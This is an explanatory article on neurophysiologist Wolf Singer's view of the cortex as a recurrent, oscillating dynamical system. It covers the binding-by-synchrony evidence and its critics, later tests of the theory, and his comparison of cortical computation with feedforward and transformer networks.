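# Wolf Singer on the cortex as a recurrent dynamical system and what it means for AI

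## From synchronous firing to a theory of the whole network, 1989 to 2016

Wolf Singer is a German neurophysiologist at the Ernst Strüngmann Institute for Neuroscience and the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt. He argues that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, computes through the changing joint activity of densely interconnected neurons that tend to oscillate. In his view, the strengths of the connections store knowledge, which the cortex matches with incoming signals as the activity unfolds. He contrasts this with artificial networks that pass signals mainly forward through layers, and proposes networks of oscillators to complement them.

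The argument began with a finding about timing in the visual system. Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes, and physiologists usually measure a neuron's response by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Each neuron there responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field, and many respond best to edges of one orientation. A single object covers many of these patches, so the brain has to register which edges belong together, a task neuroscientists call the binding problem.

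### Dedicated neurons and temporary assemblies

One solution is fixed wiring in a feedforward network, where signals pass from layer to layer in one direction. A neuron in a higher layer can collect input from several neurons below it and fire only when all of them are active. V1 edge detectors arise this way, from retinal cells whose receptive fields lie along a line. When this step is repeated over many layers, some neurons come to respond to one particular combination of features, even one as complex as a natural object. Singer (2021), in *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, calls coding by these conjunction-specific neurons a "labeled line" code, because each neuron always stands for the same combination.

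The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed another solution in 1949. He suggested that neurons for related features form an assembly, a group that cooperates briefly and then dissolves, leaving its members free to join other groups. This requires a recurrent network, in which units also influence one another in loops, so that present activity depends on past activity. The right neurons come to cooperate through what is now called Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when their activity is correlated. Neurons for edges that often occur together in natural scenes therefore become strongly linked. The cortex has plenty of connections that can support such assemblies, since its recurrent connections far outnumber the feedforward ones.

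Assemblies require far fewer neurons. Suppose a visual system works with 100 elementary features and has to register any set of four. With one dedicated neuron per set, it needs (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,921,225 neurons, and for sets of five it needs over 75 million. Assemblies reuse the same 100 neurons, which form only 4,950 pairs to link. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of assemblies, because pairwise links cannot record every fact about a set of four and no animal needs a neuron for every possible set. Singer describes how experience tunes conjunction-specific neurons to the combinations that occur often. But natural scenes contain nested relations, seen from many positions and in many contexts, so the number of useful combinations still grows much faster than the number of features.

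Assemblies have their own difficulty, which theorists call the superposition problem. Hebb thought that the members of an assembly would stand out by firing faster, but firing rates don't show which neurons belong together when two assemblies are active at once. If neurons 1 to 4 represent one object and neurons 5 to 8 another, all eight fire fast when both objects appear, and there are 35 ways to divide them into two groups of four. Singer adds that a high rate is ambiguous anyway, because it also reflects how strong the stimulus is and how well it fits the receptive field, and that cortical neurons fire so slowly that counting their spikes would take too long for the visual system.

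Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, trace the best-known solution to the binding problem to the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg, who proposed in 1981 that each neuron carries two signals. Its firing rate indicates how effectively the stimulus drives it, and the timing of its spikes indicates which assembly it belongs to, because all the neurons in an assembly fire at the same moment.

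### The recordings

Singer's laboratory found a candidate for such a tag by accident in the 1980s, while recording from the visual cortex of awake kittens. The experiments published in 1989 used anesthetized cats. The researchers recorded at pairs of sites in V1 and computed cross-correlograms, which count how often a spike at one site falls at each delay before or after a spike at the other. A peak at zero delay means the sites tend to fire together. When one continuous moving contour crossed both receptive fields, neurons up to 7 millimetres apart synchronized their spikes, to within milliseconds by Singer's account. Synchrony was weaker when two similar but separate bars drove the two sites, and weakest when the bars moved in opposite directions. Many of the neurons also fired in clusters about 25 milliseconds apart, a rhythm known as a gamma oscillation, in which activity rises and falls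 at near 40 cycles a second.

A second experiment addressed the superposition problem more directly. Engel, König and Singer (1991), in *Direct physiological evidence for scene segmentation by temporal coding*, recorded from two to four sites with overlapping receptive fields. A single light bar made all the cells synchronize, whatever orientation each responded to best. Two superimposed bars of different orientations split the same cells into two groups, with synchronous firing within each group and no correlation between them. According to Singer, all the neurons had raised their firing rates to the same extent, so an observer could not have detected the split from the rates alone.

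The group learned more about the wiring behind the effect by studying both hemispheres of the brain. In *Interhemispheric synchronization of oscillatory neuronal responses in cat visual cortex*, Engel, König and colleagues (1991) found that V1 neurons in the left and right hemispheres also synchronized, and that cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, abolished this synchrony. If a common source below the cortex had been driving both sides, the synchrony should have survived the cut. In *Structural basis of cortical synchronization. II. Effects of cortical lesions* (1995), the same operation eliminated two of three types of coupling between the hemispheres but only weakened the third. The hemispheres had also synchronized with no average time lag, even though signals need time to cross. Singer takes this as proof that neurons linked in both directions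 can fire together despite the delay.

Neurons synchronized for contours that were continuous, lay along one line, shared an orientation or moved together. Gestalt psychologists had already described how people use these same properties to group parts into wholes. These findings led to the binding-by-synchrony hypothesis, which holds that neurons responding to parts of the same object signal that the parts belong together by firing at the same moment. This synchrony can affect a receiving neuron because spikes that arrive together drive it harder than the same number of spikes spread out in time.

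The two-bar experiment is the best of this early evidence, since the wiring stayed the same while the grouping changed with the stimulus. It does not show that the brain uses the grouping. Simulated networks with stronger links between neurons tuned to related features produce the same grouping, so it could be a by-product of the wiring, with no other neurons responding to it.

### The case against synchrony as a code

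Shadlen and Movshon made that point, and several others, in what remains the most thorough critique of the hypothesis. They objected that it describes how the brain signals binding but not how the brain computes it. In an image of several overlapping arrows, two edges may lie on one line and share a color yet belong to different arrows, so a system that grouped them by the local rules of V1 would get the scene wrong. Working out which arrow lies in front requires information about surfaces and objects that V1 lacks. If higher areas work this out, the answer is already available there, and sending it back to V1 as synchrony would serve little purpose. The known feedback connections also seem too coarse to deliver it to individual neurons.

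Spikes also coincide by chance. If a neuron has ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second, four spikes will arrive within 5 milliseconds of one another only about once a second, so such a coincidence could carry meaning. But a real cortical neuron has 3,000 to 10,000 synapses and, by Shadlen and Movshon's estimate, receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it fires. In a window of 5 to 10 milliseconds, practically every incoming spike coincides with others. A window of about a millisecond would be more selective, but the published experiments mostly reported synchrony within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and Shadlen and Movshon knew of no evidence that cortical neurons could detect anything finer. If such detectors did exist, each tuned to coincidences among a particular group of inputs, they would themselves be conjunction-specific neurons, and synchrony would no longer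 reduce the need for such neurons.

They also found the evidence weaker than its reputation suggested. The 1989 report described the effect of a single long bar at widely separated sites in only two cases. Singer's group and a few others saw oscillations in about half of their recordings, while most laboratories saw them in 2 to 5 percent, and nobody had explained the difference. The discrepancy mattered because Singer's own colleagues had found that distant neurons very rarely synchronized without oscillating. If oscillations are rare, they can hardly support something as constant as seeing objects. Widespread oscillations would raise a different problem, because a 25-millisecond cycle divided into slots of 5 to 10 milliseconds has room for only a few separate assemblies.

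The worst problem for the hypothesis was the lack of a link to perception. Singer and Andreas Kreiter had answered the worry about anesthesia in 1996 by finding stimulus-dependent synchrony in the motion-sensitive middle temporal area (MT) of awake monkeys, but the monkeys did not report what they saw. Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse had monkeys judge a figure against a background, and found no difference in correlation between pairs of sites within one region and pairs that straddled the border. Shadlen and Movshon thought this was the most direct test so far, though they conceded that the correlation peaks were so broad that they might not reflect precise synchrony. Firing rates did change with perception in several experiments. Shadlen and Movshon called the theory "untenable" as proposed and suggested a better test, in which a monkey would see overlapping arrows and look to the far end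 of a cued one, and researchers would check whether two neurons synchronized more when the edges they responded to belonged to the same arrow.

Later experiments have taken up parts of that program. In *Collinear Stimuli Induce Local and Cross-Areal Coherence in the Visual Cortex*, two awake monkeys viewed a small striped patch with flanking patches either in line with it or at right angles. The aligned patches induced coherent activity within and between V1 and the next visual area, V2. This supports the Gestalt pattern, but the method images the summed activity of populations, and the monkeys only had to keep their eyes still. In *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area*, Clark and Bradley (2022) had monkeys judge moving patterns that look sometimes like one surface and sometimes like several. The activity of MT neurons varied from trial to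 trial with what the monkey saw, although the stimulus stayed the same. This fits Shadlen and Movshon's expectation that segmentation shows up beyond V1 in ordinary neural responses, but leaves open whether synchrony adds anything.

Supratim Ray and John Maunsell raised another objection in 2010 and developed it in 2015. The frequency of the gamma rhythm shifts with the strength of the stimulus and its position in the visual field, so different parts of one object can drive oscillations at different frequencies. Two groups of neurons oscillating at 40 and 50 cycles a second, for instance, go from perfect alignment to opposite phases in 50 milliseconds. Such an unstable rhythm is a poor timing signal for binding, and it may be a by-product of the way excitatory and inhibitory neurons interact. *Does the Cerebral Cortex Exploit High-Dimensional, Non-linear Dynamics for Information Processing?*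 (Singer and Lazar, 2016) accepts that frequency varies with the stimulus and that oscillations in awake animals mostly come in brief bursts.

### Singer's replies

Singer answers that the critics confused oscillation with synchrony, and that the early experiments had invited the mistake. Moving bars and gratings produce strong oscillation and synchrony together, so researchers began to treat the two as one. Many then measured oscillations in the summed signals of large populations of neurons, which are easy to record, instead of the timing of spikes. In awake animals, synchronous firing comes in short bouts at irregular intervals, and any accompanying oscillation lasts only a few cycles. Simulated recurrent networks sometimes synchronize with no detectable oscillation. Singer thinks the rates and relative timing of spikes carry the information, while oscillations help to arrange that timing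 and probably convey nothing by themselves.

This answers much of Ray and Maunsell's objection, since a bout of a few cycles need not hold a stable frequency. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that synchrony over long distances depends on oscillation, because binding is hardest over long distances. In response to the complaint that synchrony in V1 never covers a whole object, Singer concedes that V1 performs only low-level grouping and that higher areas bind whole objects. That brings the hypothesis closer to Shadlen and Movshon's view of where binding must occur.

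Singer and Lazar argue that neurons can detect synchrony because ion channels in their input branches amplify coincident signals and active cortical neurons add up their inputs over only a short time. One study they cite, by Ariav and colleagues (2003), measured submillisecond precision, although in cells of the hippocampus, not the visual cortex. Their second argument is that many synapses strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaken when the order is reversed. If the brain stores relations through such synapses, they reason, it must first express those relations in the timing of spikes, even when they are purely spatial. This supports a role for timing in learning but doesn't show that the visual system uses timing to tag objects. Neither argument explains how a neuron that constantly receives input separates meaningful coincidences from accidental ones.

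### Synchrony as one feature of a richer dynamics

By 2016 Singer's theory no longer relied on synchrony alone. Singer and Lazar start from the state space of a network, the set of all activity patterns it could be in. The activity of 100 neurons has 100 dimensions if they vary independently, but only one if they all rise and fall together. Singer and Lazar propose that the activity of the resting cortex moves through a vast, high-dimensional region of its state space, within limits set by its connections. When a stimulus arrives that those connections help to interpret, the activity collapses into a substate, a temporary and more constrained pattern specific to that stimulus. The substate represents the result of a computation that the high-dimensional activity has performed. For a simple stimulus such as a moving grating, it takes the form of synchronized oscillation.

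With this change, the theory predicts the critics' best observation. Complex stimuli should produce complex, short-lived correlations, and steady gamma should be the exception. The change also makes the theory harder to refute, because neither strong nor weak synchrony in a given experiment now counts against it by itself. Singer and Lazar partly make up for this with ten predictions. They predict, for example, that substates should show more coherence and less variability than resting activity, that natural images should produce substates more readily than unnatural ones, and that familiar substates should reappear when the animal sees nothing. They also predict that the same principle should hold in every cortical area.

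Their evidence for the collapse was still indirect. In an experiment by Lima and colleagues, monkeys watched three identical drifting gratings in a row and earned a reward for responding when one changed orientation. A cue told them whether to expect the change in the second or the third. The attended grating evoked much stronger gamma oscillations than the unattended one. Singer and Lazar thought expectation had narrowed the activity of an early visual area in advance, most likely reducing its number of dimensions. Nobody had yet measured this.

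## How the cortex is said to match what it sees with what it knows: the 2021 theory and its tests

Singer draws on reservoir computing to explain how settling into a substate could amount to a computation. In this technique, engineers feed input into a fixed recurrent network and train only a simple readout of its activity. *Cortical Dynamics* illustrates it with a pond. Stones of various sizes drop into the water at different places and times, and their waves spread, overlap and gradually die away. A trained classifier (a program that sorts patterns into categories) can use measurements of the waves at several points to reconstruct which stones fell, where and in what order.

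The water keeps a trace of earlier stones for a while, which researchers call fading memory. It also combines the inputs, and this can make a problem solvable for a classifier that only weighs its inputs and adds them up. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Drawn on paper, the four possible cases form the corners of a square. The cases (0,1) and (1,0), with answer 1, lie diagonally opposite each other, and so do (0,0) and (1,1), with answer 0. No straight line separates one pair from the other, so the simple classifier fails. Now add a third measurement, the product x1·x2, which is 1 only in the case (1,1). This lifts one corner off the paper, and a flat plane can separate the pairs. The formula

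output = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

gives the right answer in all four cases, although the classifier still does nothing but weigh and add.

Overlapping waves can supply such products. When waves of heights a and b meet, their combined energy depends on (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, whose last term contains their product. Fernando and Sojakka tried this in 2003 with a bucket of water, and a simple classifier solved XOR using the waves as input.

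Singer sees the upper layers of V1 as a reservoir with several additions. The neurons already respond to particular features, many of them to a mixture of several. They tend to oscillate, because some act as pacemakers and because excitatory neurons drive inhibitory ones, which then silence them. Signals also take different times to travel along different fibres. To predict what such a network will do next, one has to know its activity at every moment over a period as long as the longest delay, and in this sense its state space has infinitely many dimensions. The most important addition is Hebbian learning, which has tuned the connections of the cortex to combinations of features that it has often encountered.

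### From resting activity to an interpretation

People shift their gaze about three times a second, so the visual system has roughly 300 milliseconds to find the relevant knowledge and compare it with each new view. In Singer's 2021 theory, it doesn't have to search for that knowledge, because neural activity flows through the connections that store it.

Even before an image arrives, strongly connected neurons tend to be active together, so the correlations in this spontaneous activity reflect the stored priors. Input from the eyes then disturbs this activity by driving the neurons tuned to the features in the image. If some of these neurons have strong mutual connections, they reinforce one another, or resonate.

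A network of two neurons shows the principle. In this example, each neuron's activity decays on its own, and each neuron passes a fraction w of its activity to the other. If the input drives both equally, they boost each other and settle at 1/(1 − w) times the input. If the input raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, they counteract each other and settle at 1/(1 + w) times the input. With w = 0.5, the network doubles the first pattern, which fits its connections, and reduces the second to two-thirds. The network changes independent random noise in the two neurons in the same way, so they fluctuate together even without an image, with a correlation equal to w in this model.

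In the cortex, the reinforced activity spreads to neurons that the image did not drive directly. The image and the connection strengths across the whole network determine which neurons join in. The cooperating neurons no longer vary independently, so the activity has fewer dimensions. Singer concludes that the resulting substate combines the evidence from the eyes with the priors, and therefore contains more information than the evidence alone.

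The next area has to read out the result. In Singer's example, several edges of equal contrast drive a row of V1 neurons equally, but two of the edges lie along one line. The neurons that respond to those two are strongly connected to each other, so they synchronize, which makes their targets in V2 fire faster than neighbouring V2 neurons. Knowledge stored in the connections thus changes the timing of spikes in V1 and then firing rates in V2. Singer thinks that every cortical area repeats this process and that higher areas send context back to V1.

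However, the two-neuron network does its matching without oscillation or precise timing. Evidence that the cortex amplifies familiar patterns therefore supports the idea that recurrent connections store priors, but it doesn't show that synchrony carries the result of the matching.

### Staying just below the critical point

The same small network shows why stability matters. As w approaches 1, the amplification grows without limit, and above 1 the activity grows uncontrollably, much as in an epileptic seizure. The network's memory also lengthens by a factor of 1/(1 − w). If a single neuron's activity fades over about 10 milliseconds, the shared activity lasts about 100 milliseconds at w = 0.9 and about one second at w = 0.99, long enough to blend the views from three successive gaze shifts.

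A network's critical point is the border between activity that dies out and activity that sustains itself. Singer argues that the cortex operates just below this point and adjusts its distance from it through inhibition, adaptation and brain-wide chemical signals. Moving closer gives the network longer memory and lets neurons that are farther apart interact, while moving away lets it switch between states faster.

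Some evidence supports a link between criticality and memory. *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity* compares a simulated network with neurons grown in a dish. In both, the fading memory of repeatedly presented stimuli lasted longest at the critical point. Before the stimuli had been repeated, however, information about them faded faster at the critical point than below it, even though the firing lasted longer. This suggests that the longer memory depends on the network having learned the stimuli as well as on criticality.

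### The six predictions

Singer derives six predictions from the theory. One is that both feedforward and recurrent connections should store regularities of natural scenes, and that spontaneous activity should reflect those stored in the recurrent connections. Singer considers this well supported, because correlations in resting activity follow the layout of the recurrent connections and change with learning. The best causal evidence comes from other laboratories. *Active filtering* (Histed, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers used light to activate chosen neurons in the visual cortex. The local network amplified the pattern when the activated neurons preferred similar orientations, and it also amplified patterns associated with natural vision.

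Correlations do not directly reveal local wiring, though. Bondy, Haefner and Cumming (2018), in *Feedback determines the structure of correlated variability in primary visual cortex*, recorded from V1 while macaques performed different discrimination tasks on the same visual input. The pattern of correlations changed with the task, which suggests that feedback from higher areas helps shape it. Singer's theory allows for such feedback, but the feedback makes it harder to interpret correlations in V1 as priors stored there.

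Another prediction is that activity should outlast an image, so that a classifier can recover two successive images and their order. Singer tested this with Wolfgang Maass, a leading theorist of reservoir computing, in *Distributed Fading Memory for Stimulus Properties in the Primary Visual Cortex* (Nikolić, Häusler and colleagues, 2009). They recorded from up to 124 neurons at once in V1 of lightly anesthetized cats while letters flashed on a screen for 100 milliseconds each, usually with gaps of the same length. Classifiers then chose between two possible letters from a brief snapshot of the activity, so guessing would succeed half the time.

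The classifiers' accuracy for single letters approached 100 percent in some experiments, about 200 to 250 milliseconds after the letter appeared. When a second letter followed, the classifiers could still identify the first from the response to the second, in some cases almost perfectly. The response to a third letter contained much less information about the first. The responses also interacted rather than simply adding up. The second letter suppressed the lingering response to the first, and the first altered the response to the second, as one would expect if both disturbed the same network.

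This is good evidence for fading memory in the anesthetized cortex. But like all decoding experiments, it is correlational. The classifier's success shows that the information is there but doesn't show that the brain uses it. Firing rates in most of the cats were still at least twice their spontaneous level 700 milliseconds after the first letter appeared. An awake animal that keeps moving its eyes may not retain an image that long.

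### Do familiar patterns produce clearer substates?

The central prediction is still that activity collapses when a stimulus appears, becoming less variable and, for images that match stored priors, settling into more distinctive substates. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* presents recordings from anesthetized cats and awake macaques that show this drop in variability, and a model that reproduces it. In the model, variable activity represents uncertainty about the image, and that uncertainty shrinks once the image appears. The drop therefore fits Singer's theory but doesn't favor it over this explanation.

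Comparisons between natural and altered images test the role of priors more directly. Bányai and colleagues (2019), working with Singer, found that correlations between neurons in monkey V1 were more specific to individual images for natural images than for images that lacked the higher-order structure of natural scenes. Differences in firing rate did not explain the effect. *Stimulus type shapes the topology of cellular functional networks* reports a related effect in mice. Across six visual regions, different neurons filled the same roles in the network depending on the type of stimulus.

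The most detailed test also comes from Singer's group. In *Robust encoding of natural stimuli by neuronal response sequences in monkey visual cortex*, Yiling, Shapcott and colleagues used electrodes to record from V1 in two awake macaques and from the higher area V4 in two others while the animals passively viewed images. Some images appeared at once, while others faded in over as much as 1.2 seconds, which stretched out the initial response. The recording sites responded in a sequence that differed from image to image but stayed largely the same at different fading speeds.

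The researchers then compared natural scenes with warped versions, which had continuous contours but no recognizable objects, and with scrambled versions, which had neither. A decoder using the order of responses in V4 identified natural images with 83.8 percent accuracy, warped ones with 76.1 percent and scrambled ones with 68.6 percent. Results in V1 were similar. When images appeared suddenly, decoding from the order in which sites began to respond was better than chance within 50 to 70 milliseconds, while decoding from firing rates took more than 180 milliseconds to reach that level.

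Altered images also contain different edges and textures, so feedforward tuning could account for some of these differences. Yiling and colleagues argue that it can't account for all of them, because doubling the fading time lengthened the sequences only 1.56-fold. They also simulated a recurrent network of 250 neurons with Hebbian learning. Its sequences became more precise as it learned the shape of a digit, and were more variable when it was shown a new digit. The simulation shows that learned recurrent connections could produce the effect, but it doesn't show that they do so in the monkey.

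The theory also predicts that repeated exposure should make substates easier to tell apart, and that coherent activity should promote this learning. Singer cites experiments on anesthetized cats by Lazar and colleagues (2021), from the same group. After the cats had been shown a set of images many times, classifiers distinguished the responses better, and activity patterns specific to the familiar images reappeared spontaneously. Because the cats were anesthetized, reward or deliberate attention is unlikely to have driven the change. In another experiment on anesthetized cats, by Galuske and colleagues with Singer, repeatedly showing a grating enlarged the regions of cortex that responded to its orientation, but only when the grating evoked synchronized gamma activity. When it evoked a similar amount of unsynchronized firing, the responses weakened. This is some of the better evidence that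 synchrony has a function, though in learning rather than perception.

The remaining prediction, that attention and expectation should steer the network toward useful substates, has mixed support. Attention to a place in the visual field has only weak to moderate effects on firing rates and gamma oscillations in V1, though it consistently lowers correlations. Expectation had a far larger effect on gamma oscillations. In the grating experiment by Lima and colleagues, the cue raised gamma power several hundredfold while firing rates stayed similar.

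### Does gamma signal a match or a surprise?

Singer's theory is related to predictive coding, the idea that the cortex predicts its input and passes on mainly the errors. Singer proposes that the cortex signals matches and errors differently. In his theory, neurons synchronize when their input fits its surroundings and fire faster when their input is unexpected.

The evidence comes from Peter and colleagues and from Uran and colleagues, who worked with Singer and recorded from V1 in awake monkeys. When a large surface of a single color covered the receptive fields, so that the color at every point could be predicted from its surroundings, the neurons synchronized strongly in a gamma rhythm and their firing rates increased only moderately. When the researchers gave the center a different color or separated it from the background with a gray ring, the neurons there fired much faster and no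 longer synchronized with those responding to the background. Singer predicts this pattern, but it might also arise without any stored prediction, if neurons with similar input inhibit one another.

*Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability effects in reading* describes a common proposal in which slower alpha and beta rhythms carry predictions down from higher areas and gamma rhythms carry signals up from the senses. It also notes that researchers disagree about which rhythms do what.

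A recent experiment with 14 mice supports this proposal. Over several days, the mice saw sequences of four gratings in which the last always differed from the first three. When the order later became random, the same final grating evoked 1 to 2 decibels (roughly 26 to 58 percent) more gamma power in V1, and less alpha and beta power. Gamma also rose when the fourth grating unexpectedly matched the others, so a change of image can't fully explain the increase. But firing rates didn't fit Singer's scheme well. A large survey that used the same kind of sequence in mice and monkeys found no general increase in firing to surprising images across the visual cortex.

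These results count against a general rule that gamma marks a confirmed prediction. They don't refute the monkey experiments, in which one part of an image could be predicted from another. The mice had to predict what would come next, and the gamma measurements reflected the summed activity of populations of neurons, which Singer distinguishes from synchronous spikes. In a 2025 simulation, *Cortical networks with multiple interneuron types generate oscillatory patterns during predictive coding*, both the neurons that represent the image and those that signal errors develop rhythms as the network's errors shrink, with constant delays between them. The presence of a rhythm in such a circuit wouldn't be enough to show whether a prediction had succeeded.

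### How many dimensions does the cortex use?

The idea of a collapse implies that resting activity has more dimensions than the response to an image. Many neuroscientists think that the cortex always computes with few dimensions, with large numbers of neurons following a handful of underlying variables. *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be true even when the activity looks high-dimensional. In its model, two variables trace a circle, and each neuron switches on for its own half of the circle. The circle needs only two dimensions, but the number needed to capture all the neurons' on-off patterns grows without limit as neurons are added.

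They then recorded from roughly 19,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice, and estimated how many underlying variables they needed to predict one group of neurons from another. They needed about 5.5 for responses to gratings, 7 for spontaneous activity and 94 for responses to natural images. The figure for spontaneous activity fits poorly with Singer's expectation that resting activity ranges over a vast space. The variables also correlated with the mouse's running speed, which suggests that they reflect arousal as well as, or instead of, visual knowledge.

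The figure for natural images is less of a problem than it looks, because it covers responses to 1,866 different images. Each image could still evoke a low-dimensional substate, and many well-separated substates would together need many dimensions. To test the collapse directly, researchers would have to show one image many times and compare the same neurons' activity just before and during each presentation.

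The theoretical evidence is also inconclusive. Wan and Rosenbaum (2026), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, analyze networks in which a few strong patterns dominate the wiring. Such networks can still respond in many dimensions when their input is high-dimensional. They may also suppress these dominant patterns. In one example with strong negative feedback, the response to the dominant pattern was more than 11 times weaker than the response to a random one. Input that matches a network's connections therefore doesn't necessarily cause resonance. But the analysis excludes networks close to instability, where Singer places the cortex, so the disagreement depends partly on how close the cortex is to the critical point.

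### Filters and fast responses

Histed accepts that recurrent connections store knowledge about natural scenes but describes them as a filter that amplifies natural patterns and weakens others while the input lasts. The response ends soon after the input does, and the network settles within a few tens of milliseconds, without needing long reverberation. The strongest evidence against this view is the fading memory that Nikolić and colleagues found in anesthetized cats. In the awake monkeys, information about natural images did fade more slowly than information about scrambled ones, with decoding accuracy falling by about 35 percentage points per second compared with 67. But Yiling and colleagues attribute much of the sustained activity to continuing input from the image, so this result is also consistent with a filter.

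The speed of the monkeys' responses also limits what oscillations can contribute. Only two or three gamma cycles fit into 50 to 70 milliseconds, and most of the information about an image was available in the initial burst of activity. Singer acknowledges that resonance takes time to build up. Brief, non-rhythmic responses might therefore produce the first interpretation, while oscillations stabilize it for long enough to compare it with feedback or learn from it. Singer's theory allows for this, since it includes stabilization among the functions of oscillations and permits synchrony without them. But sustained oscillations would then contribute little to the initial match between an image and stored knowledge.

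## What Singer says artificial networks lack, and how the claim has held up

Singer's account of the cortex is also a criticism of artificial intelligence, which he set out in book chapters published in 2019 and 2021. He restated it with Felix Effenberger, a Frankfurt colleague who works on the computational side of the theory. In *Oscillations in Natural Neuronal Networks*, Singer and Effenberger (2025) name four features that distinguish the cortex from most artificial networks: recurrent connections, computing with time, memory and processing in one medium, and analog computation.

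They first concede that machines now outperform people at tasks that once seemed to require a highly evolved brain, and that large language models seem to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. They also acknowledge that the cortex, like artificial networks, has converging feedforward connections. In the abstract of a lecture given in Strasbourg in May 2026, *Oscillations and waves, the lingua franca of computations in the cerebral cortex*, Singer (2026) even takes the performance of AI as a sign that it captures essential properties of natural intelligence.

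### The four differences

Recurrence and time are properties of the network. The cortex is full of loops, and in Singer's theory it uses the timing of spikes, whereas a unit in a standard artificial network outputs a number with no timing of its own. According to Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Brains versus computers* (2025), which announced another Singer lecture, the most important difference is that artificial systems are "not dynamic".

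Memory and analog computation have more to do with the machine that runs the network. A conventional computer moves data between memory and a processor, while in the cortex the connections that store knowledge also process it. The cortex also works with continuous quantities, such as waves. Two waves of equal frequency and height 1 combine into a wave of height 2·cos(φ/2), where φ is their difference in phase. The combined height is 2 when the waves are in step, 1 when they are 120 degrees apart, and 0 when they are opposed. The medium adds the waves simply by carrying both. Singer thinks the brain exploits this, and the Picower Institute at MIT reports that its neuroscientist Earl Miller made a similar case for analog computation by cortical waves at the Society for Neuroscience's 2025 meeting.

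However, a digital computer can calculate the same height to any useful precision, and Singer and Effenberger simulated their own oscillator networks digitally. Analog hardware may make such calculations faster or more efficient, but it doesn't obviously make new ones possible.

Singer gave three reasons in 2021 why engineers had made little use of recurrent networks. Conventional computers perform operations one after another, so they are slow at simulating many simultaneous interactions. Recurrent activity is hard to keep stable. And nobody had built satisfactory hardware for Hebbian connections. The first reason was already out of date, since graphics processors carry out thousands of operations at once, and Singer and Effenberger credit these chips with much of AI's progress. But this parallelism favors feedforward networks, because a recurrent network usually has to finish one step before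 it can start the next. Singer and Effenberger say that designers avoid temporal dynamics for this reason.

### Unrolling the loops

Mathematically, the border between recurrent and feedforward networks is less sharp than the comparison suggests. Let h₀ be a recurrent network's initial activity, x₁, x₂ and x₃ its inputs at three successive steps, U its input connections, W its recurrent connections and f the response function of its units. After three steps, its activity is

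h₃ = f(W·f(W·f(W·h₀ + U·x₁) + U·x₂) + U·x₃)

The same formula describes a three-layer feedforward network in which every layer has identical connections and receives new input. Engineers call this conversion from recurrent to feedforward "unrolling", and it works for any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of discrete steps.

Singer accepts this in principle but considers it impractical. In 2019 he called the number of layers needed for something like speech "prohibitive". In 2021 he added that unrolling requires dividing the interactions into discrete steps, which may not be possible in a natural system, and that it would take more hardware and time than a brain could spare.

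The argument that unrolling a recurrent network takes too many connections is sound for brains. A recurrent network of 1,000 fully connected units has a million connections, and a physical copy for each of 300 steps would need 300 million. A computer, however, can store the connections once and reuse them. In *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), van Bergen and Kriegeskorte ask whether a network is realistic for the device that has to run it. Some recurrent networks stay manageable when unrolled, and only those that become unworkably deep have no feedforward substitute. They also reverse the usual objection by pointing out that feedforward networks are recurrent networks without loops.

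Continuous time is a weaker obstacle. Neuroscientists routinely simulate continuous processes in small steps, and 300 milliseconds of cortical activity takes 300 steps of one millisecond. Singer and Effenberger did much the same when they fed their networks images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, over 784 steps. Unless the cortex depends on details too brief for any practical step to capture, the remaining problem is again the computing resources required.

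In two vision experiments, recurrence made networks more compact or more flexible, but not more accurate for the same amount of computation. Some of the best feedforward vision networks of the late 2010s, known as residual networks, closely resemble unrolled recurrent ones. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe an experiment by Liao and Poggio, who made the layers of residual networks share connections, as the layers of an unrolled recurrent network would. The networks performed about as well as before with far fewer adjustable values. In the other experiment, Spoerer and colleagues let a recurrent network stop once its confidence about an image reached a threshold, so it ran longer on hard images. By changing the threshold, they could match the accuracy of three different feedforward networks, but the recurrent network needed about as many operations as each of them.

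### Is a transformer a labeled-line code?

Most large language models are transformers, which Singer and Effenberger treat as an extension of labeled-line coding. They therefore think transformers share its main weakness, the need for more and more units as the number of possible combinations grows. This claim is hard to reconcile with attention, a transformer's central operation.

A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies each list by three learned matrices to produce three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. To update token i, the layer compares its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every token j that it may draw on, by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With d as the length of the lists, this gives a score:

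sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The layer then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Finally, it averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the token's representation.

If "bank" in the sentence "The river burst its bank" has a score of 3 with "river", 1 with "burst" and 0 with the other words, including itself, the weights are about 78 percent for "river", 11 percent for "burst" and 4 percent for each of the rest. The new representation of "bank" therefore draws mostly on "river". In "The firm sued its bank", the same matrices produce different scores and a different result. The layer contains no unit reserved for the combination of "river" and "bank". For 100 tokens it scores 4,950 pairs of different tokens, whatever those tokens are. Doubling the text length roughly quadruples that number, which is a large increase in computation but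 far from a combinatorial explosion.

In this respect attention is closer to Hebb's assemblies than to labeled lines. Stored connections and current input determine a temporary grouping of tokens, and the same tokens can form other groups in the next layer. Most transformers also run several sets of matrices in parallel, so a token can belong to several groups at once. The superposition problem hardly arises, because each token keeps its own position and the attention weights specify which tokens are grouped together.

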